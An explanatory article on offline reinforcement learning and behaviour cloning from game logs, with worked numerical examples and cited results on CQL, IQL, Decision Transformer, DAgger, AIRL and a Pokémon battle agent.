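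The update can combine parts of different games. Suppose two games pass through the same junction, and there is no discounting. In game 1, the player loses 1 point on the way to the junction and leaves by an exit worth 2, for a total of 1. In game 2, the player begins somewhere else, loses 4 points on the way and leaves by an exit worth 10, for a total of 6. Training settles on values of 2 and 10 for the two exits, so the step from the first start to the junction is worth

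−1 + max(2, 10) = 9

An agent at the first start can therefore earn 9, although neither player did. A clone has seen each exit taken once, so it takes each exit half the time and earns an average of −1 + (2 + 10)/2 = 5.

This is known as *stitching*, and it works only if both games reach the same state. If the player in game 2 was carrying a key that opened the better exit, and the log doesn't mention the key, the agent can't actually get the 9 points. In a game with detailed states, two players may never be in exactly the same one. Char, Mehta and colleagues (2022) point out in *BATS* that a table built only from logged states leaves the agent little or no choice. Their method uses a learned model of the game to plan short connections between logged states, and penalizes those connections because they may be wrong. Most other methods rely on a neural network to give similar states similar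 values.

### Why untried actions look too good

Now suppose the junction has a third exit that nobody took, and it leads to a dead end worth nothing. The network still produces a value for it, say 15. The step to the junction then appears to be worth 14, and the agent will choose the dead end. An agent that could play would try the exit, receive nothing and lower its estimate. A fixed log contains no transition through that exit, so more training on the log never corrects the estimate.

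This can happen even if the network's estimates are not too high on average, because taking the maximum favors the ones that are. Suppose there are five untried exits, each worth 8 points, and the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that the network values at least one of these exits at 13 points, more than the 10 points for the best exit in the log.

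These errors also spread to earlier states, because each target contains another estimate. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu et al., 2019) shows that the error after each round of updates is at most the error added in that round plus γ times the largest expected error at the next step from the previous round. If every round adds an error of up to 1 point and γ is 0.99, the total is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100 points.

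Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. In one test, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same transitions, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from a trained expert, and the offline agent soon learned to take actions that the expert would not have taken. Its value estimates grew rapidly, and it failed to learn the task.

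More data of the same kind may not help. On a simulated running task with expert data, Kumar, Fu and colleagues found that the agent's value estimates were large and positive while its actual returns were negative, and adding samples did not close the gap. Levine and colleagues describe an "unlearning" effect in such experiments, in which the return improves at first and then falls sharply as training continues. The effect resembles overfitting but persists with larger datasets.

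The agent may also learn to choose extreme actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compares the size of logged actions with the size of the actions that a network rated highest. The logged actions averaged about 60–80% of the maximum size, but the highest-rated actions were almost always at the edge of the allowed range. In a game with a joystick, the equivalent would be an agent that always pushes the stick as far as it goes because the logs contain few examples of players doing so.

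### Three ways to limit the damage

One remedy is to keep the agent close to what the players did. BCQ, a method by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a model to propose actions that are likely in the log, allows small adjustments to them, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. They prove that, in a finite game without chance events, a simpler version does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, starting from any state in the log.

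Staying close can be too restrictive if most of the players played badly. Suppose 95 of 100 players leave the junction by the 2-point exit and five by the 10-point exit. An agent that has to match these frequencies will usually take the worse exit. Kumar, Fu and colleagues instead allow any action whose probability in the log is above a threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the agent can take the 10-point exit every time, but it can't take the exit that nobody tried.

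Another remedy is to lower the estimates for actions outside the log. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a penalty to the usual training error. A common version minimises

λ E[ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_log)] + ½ E[(Q(s, a_log) − target)²]

where a_log is the player's action, the sum runs over all possible actions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term ln Σ exp Q(s, a) is a smooth version of the maximum. At the junction, with estimates of 2, 10 and 15, it is about 15.01. The two logged exits average 6, so the penalty is about 9 before multiplying by λ. Training reduces it mainly by lowering the 15, and no logged transition pulls that estimate back up. The estimates of 2 and 10 are more stable because moving them away from the logged rewards increases the second part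 of the formula.

If λ is large enough, then with high probability CQL does not overestimate the policy's value. This guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so CQL can still overestimate the value of an individual action. With more data, a smaller λ is enough. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues report final returns two to five times those of earlier offline methods on many tasks.

A simpler penalty depends on how often an action appears in the log. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022), a theoretical comparison of learning from rewards with copying the logged actions, analyses an algorithm that subtracts such a penalty from the reward at every update.

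The remaining option is never to evaluate an untried action during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces a version called IQL. It replaces the maximum in the target with V(s′), a value for the next state that depends only on the actions players took there. The program finds V(s) by minimising the weighted squared difference between V(s) and Q(s, a) over the logged actions. The weight is τ when Q is above V and 1 − τ when it is below.

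If players took the 2-point and 10-point exits equally often, the result is

V = 10τ + 2(1 − τ)

At τ = 0.5, the junction is worth 6, the ordinary average. It is worth 9.2 at τ = 0.9 and 9.92 at τ = 0.99. The third exit has no effect on any of these values. A good action raises the value less when few players took it. If only one player in ten took the 10-point exit, the junction would be worth 6 at τ = 0.9 and 9.3 at τ = 0.99. A higher τ brings the value closer to that of the best logged action but makes training harder.

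Kostrikov and colleagues apply this uneven weighting only to the choice of action. If they applied it to individual outcomes too, a bad risk that happened to turn out well would look like a good decision. The Q estimates therefore average over lucky and unlucky outcomes before the program compares actions.

All three remedies still depend on coverage. If no player had taken the 10-point exit, a cautious agent would leave by the 2-point exit, however good its algorithm. Overestimation also remains an unsolved problem. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another way to reduce it, which is to compute targets from actions for which the network's estimates are less uncertain.

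### Copying the better actions more

IQL's values do not say how to act, so the method needs a further step to produce a policy. It trains one by behaviour cloning, but each logged action counts according to its estimated *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the state's value. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) writes the loss as

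L(π) = −E[w(s, a) ln π(a | s)], with w(s, a) = exp(β [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

where the average runs over the logged states and actions. A larger weight makes the policy copy an action more. If β = 0, every weight is 1 and the formula becomes

L(π) = −E[ln π(a | s)]

This is the ordinary behaviour cloning loss. As β grows, the policy moves from copying the players' average behaviour towards always choosing the logged action with the highest estimate.

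The table shows the effect at the junction, assuming that players took both exits equally often, that V is 6 and that the value estimates are correct. The last column gives the average total for an agent that begins at the first start.

| β | Weight of the 2-point exit | Weight of the 10-point exit | Chance of taking the 10-point exit | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 5 |
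| 0.1 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 69% | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 7.39 | 98% | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 54.6 | 99.97% | 9.0 |

A high β also makes the policy more sensitive to errors in Q. Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weights at 100 so that a few overestimated actions can't dominate training. Another option is to give actions with a positive advantage a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. The Metamon project compared several weightings on human Pokémon battles.

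### Asking for a particular return

An agent can also use rewards without estimating values. The best-known example, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), labels each step with the *return-to-go*, the undiscounted sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. In the earlier treasure hunt, the rewards were 0, 10, 0 and 50, so the returns-to-go are 60, 60, 50 and 50.

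A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then learns to predict the player's action from the recent states, actions and returns-to-go. When the agent plays, its designer sets a target return, such as 60. After the agent picks up the 10-point coin, the program lowers the target to 50. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that designers generally set the first target above the highest theoretically possible return, to encourage the model to play as well as it can.

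The training is ordinary supervised learning, so it doesn't require estimating the value of an untried action. On four Atari games, Chen and colleagues trained the model on 1% of the experience that another agent had collected while learning. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, the model scored 268 on Breakout, compared with 211 for CQL and 139 for cloning. On Qbert it scored 15, while CQL scored 104 and cloning 17.

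The method is much weaker when an agent has to combine games. Suppose the log has two games from the first start, one in which the player went to the junction and earned 1 point, and one in which the player turned away and earned 3. A Decision Transformer given a high target return will probably turn away, because the 3-point game is the highest-scoring one in the log from that start. A value-learning agent will go to the junction, because training has passed the value of the 10-point exit back to the first step.

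Results from Kostrikov and colleagues show how much this can matter. In the maze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal, and the data for the larger mazes contained few or no good routes from start to finish. The scores below are averages over the datasets in each row. An expert scores about 100, and "best tenth" means cloning only the 10% of the data with the highest returns.

| Datasets | Cloning | Cloning the best tenth | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL |
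|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for walking, running and hopping | 52 | 74 | 75 | 78 | 77 |
| Two for a small maze | 50 | 57 | 56 | 79 | 75 |
| Four for larger mazes | 0 | 5 | 0 | 36 | 57 |

Copying only the best episodes works nearly as well as learning values on the nine movement datasets, which contain many good episodes, but it achieves almost nothing in the larger mazes. Someone choosing a method for a game log could therefore start by checking whether the log contains complete examples of the play they want. Despite the failure in the mazes, return-conditioned models can sometimes stitch together parts of different episodes. Chen and colleagues trained one on random walks through a small graph and obtained shortest paths.

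Luck causes a different problem. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game with three actions that players take equally often. One always pays 1 point. Another is a gamble that pays 1 point half the time but loses 2.5 points on average, and the third is a gamble that never pays exactly 1. Among the episodes that earned 1 point, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble. A model asked for 1 point copies those proportions and earns

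⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

Selecting only the episodes that earned 1 point removes the gambles that lost, which makes gambling look better than it is. More data doesn't correct this bias. Value learning avoids it by averaging the wins and losses for each action.

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, groups episodes by the agent's behaviour, trying to leave out anything that depended on chance, and replaces each episode's return with the group's average. They compared it with a Decision Transformer and CQL on three games with chance events, including Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random. The best possible average score in each game is 1.

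| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL did worse than the Decision Transformer on Connect Four, so learning values is not always better, even in a game with chance events. Logs of human play contain a lot of luck, including shuffled cards, random damage and opponents' blunders. If a player plays badly but wins because her opponent made a mistake, the return-to-go still labels all her actions as examples of how to win.

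### Good scores from wrong rewards

An agent can do well even if its rewards are wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, including CQL, IQL and the Decision Transformer. On several Hopper datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards often did better than cloned agents and the policy that collected the data, and a few did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

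Li and colleagues explain this by a combination of cautious algorithms and helpful data. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so the longer episodes in the data tend to be the better ones. For the tests with wrong rewards, the researchers also removed the final transitions, in which the robot fell. A cautious algorithm avoids actions that lead to situations missing from the data, so it keeps the robot upright. They call this a "survival instinct", although it results from the penalty on unfamiliar situations rather than from any goal of surviving.

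Cloning doesn't have the same effect, because it copies each action regardless of where it leads. In a small grid world from the paper, recordings stop early if the player touches lava but continue if she reaches a key. A clone sometimes walks into the lava. A cautious offline learner reaches the key with any of the three wrong rewards, because only the path to the key has data all the way along it.

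The effect depends on the dataset and the algorithm. In the data for HalfCheetah, a running task, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. Agents trained on wrong rewards there mostly did no better than cloning. The true reward also mattered more in datasets that mixed many kinds of behaviour, where an agent could stay within the data and still behave badly. In expert data, staying within the data means playing like the expert. With wrong rewards, CQL failed almost completely on every dataset for one walking task, while the Decision Transformer was mostly unaffected by the reward.

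This makes it harder to judge a reward model by the score of the agent trained on it. If the agent does well, the learned reward may be good, or the algorithm may simply have stayed close to useful data. Beating cloning doesn't settle the question, since agents trained on wrong rewards can do that too. Li and colleagues recommend training the same algorithm on the same data with wrong rewards as a control. They also propose a measure of how much the data helps:

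estimated bias = J* / (J* − J_worst)

Here J* is the best achievable return and J_worst is the lowest return among the agents trained on zero, random and negated rewards. If J* is 100, the result is 5 when J_worst is 80 and 1.25 when J_worst is 20. A score of 85 by an agent trained on a learned reward is weak evidence for the reward model in the first case and much stronger evidence in the second.

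The ORIL tests described earlier included agents trained on fixed labels instead of a learned reward, which is close to such a control. These agents did almost as well at putting objects in a box, so that task is a poor test of the learned reward's quality. They did much worse on the insertion task, where the learned reward probably did matter.

How far this applies to a game log depends on how its episodes end. If recordings stop when a character dies, a cautious agent may learn to stay alive whatever reward it is trained on. In a two-player match, both players' episodes end at the same moment, so their length doesn't distinguish the winner from the loser. Li and colleagues warn that even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour if the bias in the data conflicts with what the designer wants.

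## How does learning a reward differ from copying the players' actions?

The same log can train both an offline learner and a clone. The table compares cloning with the two main ways of using a reward.

| | Behaviour cloning | Inverse reinforcement learning | Offline reinforcement learning from logged rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learns | A policy | A reward, and then a policy that maximises it | The value of actions, and a policy based on it |
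| Data it needs | Observations and actions | Observations and actions | Observations, actions, rewards and next states |
| Access to the game | None | Usually a copy in which to practise | None |
| Main sources of error | Situations the players never reached, and misleading cues | A wrong behavioural model, and rewards that fit the log equally well | Overestimated values for untried actions |
| If the game changes | It keeps choosing the old actions | The reward may still apply, but the agent must train again | The logged transitions may no longer be true |

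### How a clone's mistakes add up

Suppose a clone disagrees with the player in 1% of the situations in her log. When the clone plays the game itself, one wrong action can take it somewhere she never went, where it has no example to follow and may go wrong again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can therefore grow with the square of the episode's length. If each step costs between 0 and 1 point, then

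clone's expected cost ≤ player's expected cost + T²ε

where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate in the player's situations. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.01, or 100 points. If each mistake cost one point and had no further effect, it would be 100 × 0.01, or 1 point.

The clone can't lose more than 100 points in a 100-step episode, so the bound doesn't rule out complete failure. The actual loss is usually smaller. On a path along a cliff, for example, the clone might earn 1 point per step until its first mistake and nothing after that. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, it would lose about 37 of the 100 points on average. On a 10-step path it would lose about half a point, so making the path ten times as long makes the loss about 70 times as large.

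A follow-up by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gives a more favourable bound, in which the extra cost is at most uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the player takes over immediately afterwards. It is large on the cliff and small in an open field. The error rate ε also has a new meaning, because it now refers to the situations that the *clone* reaches. To keep that rate low, the clone has to learn from those situations, which is the purpose of the paper's algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation):

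1. Train a clone on the player's episodes.
2. Let the clone play, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the player what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the data, train a new clone and go back to step 2.

The researchers used DAgger to train an agent for the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a person as the expert. A log of past games doesn't contain the labels needed in step 3, so DAgger is only an option if players are available to label new situations. An agent that practises with an inferred reward also relies on access to the game, but it avoids the problem by reaching unfamiliar situations during training and learning how to get out of them.

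### When the length of the episode stops mattering

The quadratic bound made cloning from a fixed log look unsuitable for long games. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that this was too pessimistic. They studied cloning with its ordinary loss, −ln π(a | s). If the player always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

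J(player) − J(clone) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here J is the expected return, R is the largest possible total reward in an episode, |Π| is the number of policies the clone could have learned, and n is the number of recorded episodes. With a million possible policies, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the clone loses at most 1.4% of R, for episodes of any length.

The older result starts from the share of *steps* that the clone gets wrong, while Foster and colleagues look at the share of *episodes* in which it makes any mistake, so the two results don't contradict each other. An error rate of 1% per step could mean one or more mistakes in 63% of 100-step episodes, or constant mistakes in one episode out of 100. In the second case, the clone loses at most 1% of R. The share of episodes with a mistake is the same whether the player or the clone is in control, because the two play identically until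 they first disagree. The player's log can therefore be used to estimate how often the clone will go wrong when it plays alone.

The dependence on length disappears only under certain conditions.

| Condition | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The total reward has a fixed limit, however long the episode | The bound on the loss grows in proportion to length |
| The clone uses the same parameters at every step | The bound gains another factor of length |
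| The policies available to the clone include the player's own | Errors due to the mismatch can grow with length again |

A win or loss at the end of a match meets the condition on total reward, but a point for every coin in an endless game does not. Nearly all practical clones meet the condition on parameters. The last condition is the most doubtful for human play, because a log can omit something the player knew, such as whether she had a key, and then no policy based on the log can reproduce her choices exactly.

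People also vary their actions in the same situation. With a fixed limit on the total reward, episode length still doesn't matter, but in the worst case the error falls only with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the error takes four times as much data. If the total reward can grow with episode length, the number of episodes needed may grow with the square of that length.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, when a policy uses the same parameters at every step, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on these bounds for every possible set of policies. DAgger can still help in particular cases, such as when the expert's opening move is very hard to copy but the correction after a poor opening is easy to learn.

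In the experiments, clones of a simulated walking robot and of an agent that played the Atari game Beamrider did no worse over longer episodes. Clones that had to close brackets in the right order did worse on longer sequences, apparently because these required a more complex expert. The clones used the same neural network design as the experts, so the condition on available policies was automatically met.

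Games with continuous actions, such as moving a joystick, may be harder. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that longer demonstrations don't help. If each step magnifies a small steering error by 10%, the error is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure alone cannot avoid this growth, but the problem seems milder when players choose from a list of actions, as in Pokémon. The walking robot had continuous actions and showed no such growth, so this too is a worst case.

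### Cues that go with an action but don't cause it

A clone can also fail when it predicts the player's actions very well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone has no cue to start braking. A clone that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrians in front of the car, and it drives better. This is *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the action without causing it.

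The researchers reproduced the effect in MountainCar, Hopper and three Atari games by showing the clone its previous action, using demonstrations from programs. Clones with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to play as well as ordinary clones or never caught up. In Pong, the clone with more information predicted actions in unseen recordings better but scored fewer points. In a *Grand Theft Auto V* driving test that the paper cites, a clone that saw the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Accuracy on held-out logs can therefore be a poor guide to which clone will play better.

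Memory helps an agent in games where players see only part of the state, but it also contains the agent's previous actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes clones that learn to repeat their last action. If a player changes which buttons she is pressing twice a second and the log has 20 steps a second, repeating the last action is right 90% of the time. But a clone that learns this rule may never start moving.

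De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could switch each input on or off, then searched for the best combination. They compared combinations either by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the policies play and measuring their returns. The second method uses the reward to identify which cues matter. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people were looking, which ordinary game logs don't contain. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, apart from the general but labor-intensive option of asking an expert, as in DAgger. It also notes that researchers disagree about the cause, with some blaming the effect of the clone's actions on its later observations instead of causal confusion.

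Like a model that copies actions, a reward model can learn the wrong cues. If every coin in the recorded mazes lies beside a torch, it may give points for torches. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes tests on three robot tasks in which reward models trained on comparisons between trajectories picked up the wrong cues, even with large numbers of comparisons. A logged score is safer in this respect because the game calculates it from the right events.

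### What carries over to a changed game

If a designer moves a wall in the maze, some of the turns a clone has learned will be wrong, but the exit will still be worth 5 points. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) presents AIRL, a method designed to recover rewards that still work after such a change.

An inferred reward doesn't automatically have this property. If it can depend freely on both the state and the action, the simplest version of AIRL ends with

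f(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

where π is the expert's policy. Suppose the player turned left at a junction 90% of the time. Turning left then earns −0.11 and turning right earns −2.30. If a new wall turns the left-hand passage into a dead end, the agent still earns more for turning left. It has a reward function, but the function only encourages it to copy.

The full method therefore splits f into two parts:

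f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward that the researcher keeps, and h absorbs how promising each state is in the original game. As in GAIL, a classifier compares the expert's steps with the agent's, but AIRL calculates the probability that a step came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π_agent(a | s))

Training the classifier adjusts g and h. Afterwards, the researcher discards h and trains a new agent on g in the changed game.

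Fu and colleagues prove that this can recover the true reward, apart from a constant, in a game without chance events. The proof assumes that the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model and that the true reward depends only on the state. A game that deducts a point for pressing a button, whatever happens next, would violate the assumption about the reward. The proof also requires the learned reward to depend only on the state.

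The way the game moves from state to state must also meet a condition. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and a chain of such links must connect every state to every other. A maze in which the player can stand still or step to a neighbouring square meets this condition. Adding a countdown clock to the state breaks it, because all the states that can follow a given state have the same time on the clock, so states with different times are never linked.

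In one test, the researchers trained on a maze with a passage on one side of a wall, then moved the passage to the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently produced agents that reached the goal. In another test, a four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the AIRL reward turned its body and crawled with its back legs, scoring 130. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −59, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 316.

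The recovered reward was therefore far more useful than the old policy, although it gave less than half the score of the true reward. The comparison also depends on extra training, since the AIRL agent trained again with the damaged body and the GAIL policy did not. The demonstrations came from trained agents, so the tests don't show whether rewards inferred from people transfer as well. Restricting the reward to states can also reduce performance. On an ordinary running task with no change to the robot, it lowered AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892, below the 988 reported for a random policy.

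### When rewards help even with expert data

It is less obvious why rewards should help if the game stays the same and the players are experts. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* addresses this case. With perfect expert data and no assumptions about the game, neither approach has an advantage in the worst case, because both have to guess in situations that the expert never reached. The paper finds that offline learning can do better in three circumstances:

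- **The agent starts from different places than the expert did.** The log may still contain useful steps, but in the wrong proportions for the new starting points.
- **Only a few situations are critical.** In a wide room, many directions lead to the door, and the rewards help the learner find one that is good enough. A clone tries to reproduce the expert's particular choices. Along a cliff, where every step is critical, this advantage disappears.
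- **The task is long and the expert data includes mistakes.** Failed attempts show an offline learner which actions to avoid, while a clone would copy them.

Offline learning from noisy play can beat cloning from the same amount of *perfect* play if episodes have a limited total reward and the noisy data covers what a good policy needs. For a fixed amount of data, the bound on the offline learner's error grows with the square root of the episode length, while the bound for cloning grows in proportion to the length.

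The researchers tested this on simulated robot tasks, using data generated by scripted programs. The table gives success rates for cloning and for CQL, the method that lowers the estimated value of actions outside the log.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
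| Pick, place, open and grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

Without tuning, CQL was about as good as cloning or worse. The researchers tuned it by watching its value estimates during training and adjusting the network, without letting the agent play. They gave cloning an advantage by reporting its best version from any point in training. In a medium-sized maze, tuned CQL succeeded in 56% of attempts and cloning in 53% when the expert data had the usual starting positions. With more varied starting positions, the rates were 67% and 55%. In a large maze, both almost always failed. The differences were smaller and less consistent on human demonstrations.

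For a game studio, this suggests keeping failed attempts in logs that record rewards and setting aside time for tuning. Cloning remains the simpler choice if the players are excellent, the agent will start where they did, and nearly every action must be exact.

### When many answers are right

A player often has several good moves but habitually chooses one. To copy her, a program has to learn that habit as well as which moves are good. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, by Nirmit Joshi and colleagues, analyses this difference for tasks with a single step, such as answering a question.

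Cloning theory usually assumes that the *demonstrator* is simple, meaning that her policy belongs to a limited set of candidates. Foster and colleagues make this assumption and write the size of the set as |Π|. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the *reward* is simple, meaning that the rule for what counts as a correct answer belongs to a limited set, and they let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way.

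If players always choose correct moves, assuming that the reward belongs to a small set is strictly weaker than assuming that the players' way of choosing moves does. Any small set of possible players can be turned into an equally small set of possible rewards by counting a move as correct whenever a given player might choose it. The reverse isn't possible, because many different players can be perfect under the same reward. Suppose there are ten positions with three winning moves each. One reward covers all the winning moves, but a player could choose at random from any non-empty subset of the three in each position. There are seven such subsets per position, so 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, different players would all be perfect.

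The paper proves that maximising likelihood, as behaviour cloning does, can fail under the weaker assumption. For example, suppose there are 20 possible moves and two candidate rules for which ones win. Rule A has 11 winning moves and rule B has 10. They share only one, and the player always makes that move. A program that models her as choosing evenly among the winning moves, and maximises likelihood, will pick rule B, because her move has a probability of 1/10 under rule B and 1/11 under rule A. If rule A is true, an agent that chooses evenly among rule B's winning moves will win only 10% of the time. More recordings of the same move won't correct the mistake.

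Joshi and colleagues give a different learner that avoids this failure. When every demonstrated answer is correct, it works as follows:

1. Give each candidate rule a weight of 1.
2. For each new question, choose the answer with the most total weight behind it, counting every rule that calls the answer correct.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and set the weight of any rule that calls it wrong to 0.
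4. Double the weight of each rule that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's own.

In the example, both rules support the shared move, so the learner chooses it and wins. The learner never finds out whether its own answers were right. Even so, the total weight cannot increase, and the true rule's weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes, that weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the starting total, so

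M ≤ log₂|R|

where |R| is the number of candidate rules. With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however many correct answers each question has. Without the doubling in step 4, a simple majority vote could make hundreds.

A similar procedure works with a fixed set of demonstrations and with imperfect demonstrators. It matches the demonstrator's expected reward to within a chosen margin, but isn't designed to match how often she gives each answer. The number of demonstrations required grows with the logarithm of |R|, although imperfect demonstrators can slow learning.

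Joshi and colleagues apply this argument to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a language model on questions paired with good answers. Developers usually maximise the likelihood of those answers, which is behaviour cloning. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, but a user needs only one. On this view, maximising likelihood makes the model learn how particular experts write when it could be learning what makes a solution correct.

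This result is about how much data a learner needs, and keeping a weight for every possible rule is impractical when the rules are large neural networks. The result also treats a whole answer as one action. For games with many steps, the paper cites a similar method from Syed and Schapire (2007), which requires knowing how the game responds to each action.

### Where the two approaches coincide

Cloning and reward learning can produce the same policy. The simple version of AIRL already showed one way, because the logarithm of the expert's policy can serve as a reward. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, use this connection deliberately. They train a clone q and turn it into a reward by comparing it with a default policy p, such as choosing at random:

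r(s, a) = α ln(q(a | s) / p(a | s))

Suppose there are four possible moves, α is 1, and the clone goes right 85% of the time and makes each other move 5% of the time. Going right earns ln(0.85 / 0.25), or 1.22, and any other move earns −1.61. In unfamiliar situations, the clone should follow the default policy, so every action earns 0. Ordinary networks can behave unpredictably far from their training data, so the researchers had to adapt the network to do this.

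The clone is already optimal for this reward if training also penalizes the agent, with strength α, for departing from the default policy, so training with the same penalty would produce the clone again. With a smaller penalty and more experience, the agent can improve on the clone, partly by learning to get back to familiar situations, where the expert's actions earn positive rewards. Watson and colleagues show that this extra training is unnecessary if the demonstrations have enough coverage. In their method, inverse reinforcement learning extends cloning by letting the agent also use experience from outside the demonstrations.

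The two approaches also overlap in Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano argues that this method directly imitates the expert even though it trains agents on rewards. It reproduces every habit that the features measure, whether or not the habit is useful. In Christiano's example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, but the agent can't learn how. The inferred reward may then focus on stars because they distinguish the human from the agent. The agent keeps trying for stars and scores very few points, even if it could otherwise have matched the human's score. Christiano suggests that the human record new demonstrations without collecting stars.

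## Does using recorded rewards beat copying on real human play?

Whether using recorded rewards beats copying has depended on the task and the method. Agents trained with rewards played Pokémon better than agents trained to copy the play in the same battles. In StarCraft II, only a few reward-based methods beat copying, and on human demonstrations of robot tasks, the standard reward-based methods usually did worse than copying.

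### Metamon: the same battles with four losses

Grigsby and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 950,000 trajectories they had rebuilt from human Pokémon battles. They trained transformers with about 15, 50 and 200 million parameters, and at each size they changed only the loss:

L = E[−w(h, a) ln π(a | h) − λ Q(h, π)]

Here h is the model's summary of the battle so far, a is the player's action, and Q(h, π) is the average estimated value of the actions the policy would choose. The first term is the weighted cloning loss described earlier, in which the weight w depends on the action's advantage A. The second term pushes the policy towards actions with high estimated values, even if no player tried them.

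| Loss | Weight w | λ | Weight if A = 2 | Weight if A = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | exp(0.5A), within fixed limits | 0 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| Binary | 1 if A > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Binary with maximum value | Same as binary | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers tried the plain binary loss only at the smallest size. They tested the agents against six rule-based opponents and against a small clone with a simpler design. In both tests, the agents trained with rewards clearly did better than the clones at every size. The choice among the three reward-based losses made little difference. Larger clones tended to play better, while size mattered less for the agents trained with rewards. The binary loss only leaves out the worse actions, so most of the benefit may have come from not copying bad moves.

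The value estimates also helped the agents plan. Each network learned policies for several discount factors at once, and the policies that gave more weight to distant rewards won more often.

Part of the clones' disadvantage came from the guesses that filled in players' missing actions. A 15-million-parameter clone trained on better guesses outperformed the 200-million-parameter clone trained on the original guesses, though it still did worse than the agents trained with rewards. The researchers did not retrain the larger clones on the better guesses, so the true gap between clones and reward-trained agents at 200 million parameters may be smaller than they measured.

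The largest agent trained with the exponential loss then played people on Pokémon Showdown's ranked ladder. Based on the site's ratings, it had a 41 to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, depending on which of the game's four oldest generations it was playing. The best human players have a 74 to 90% chance.

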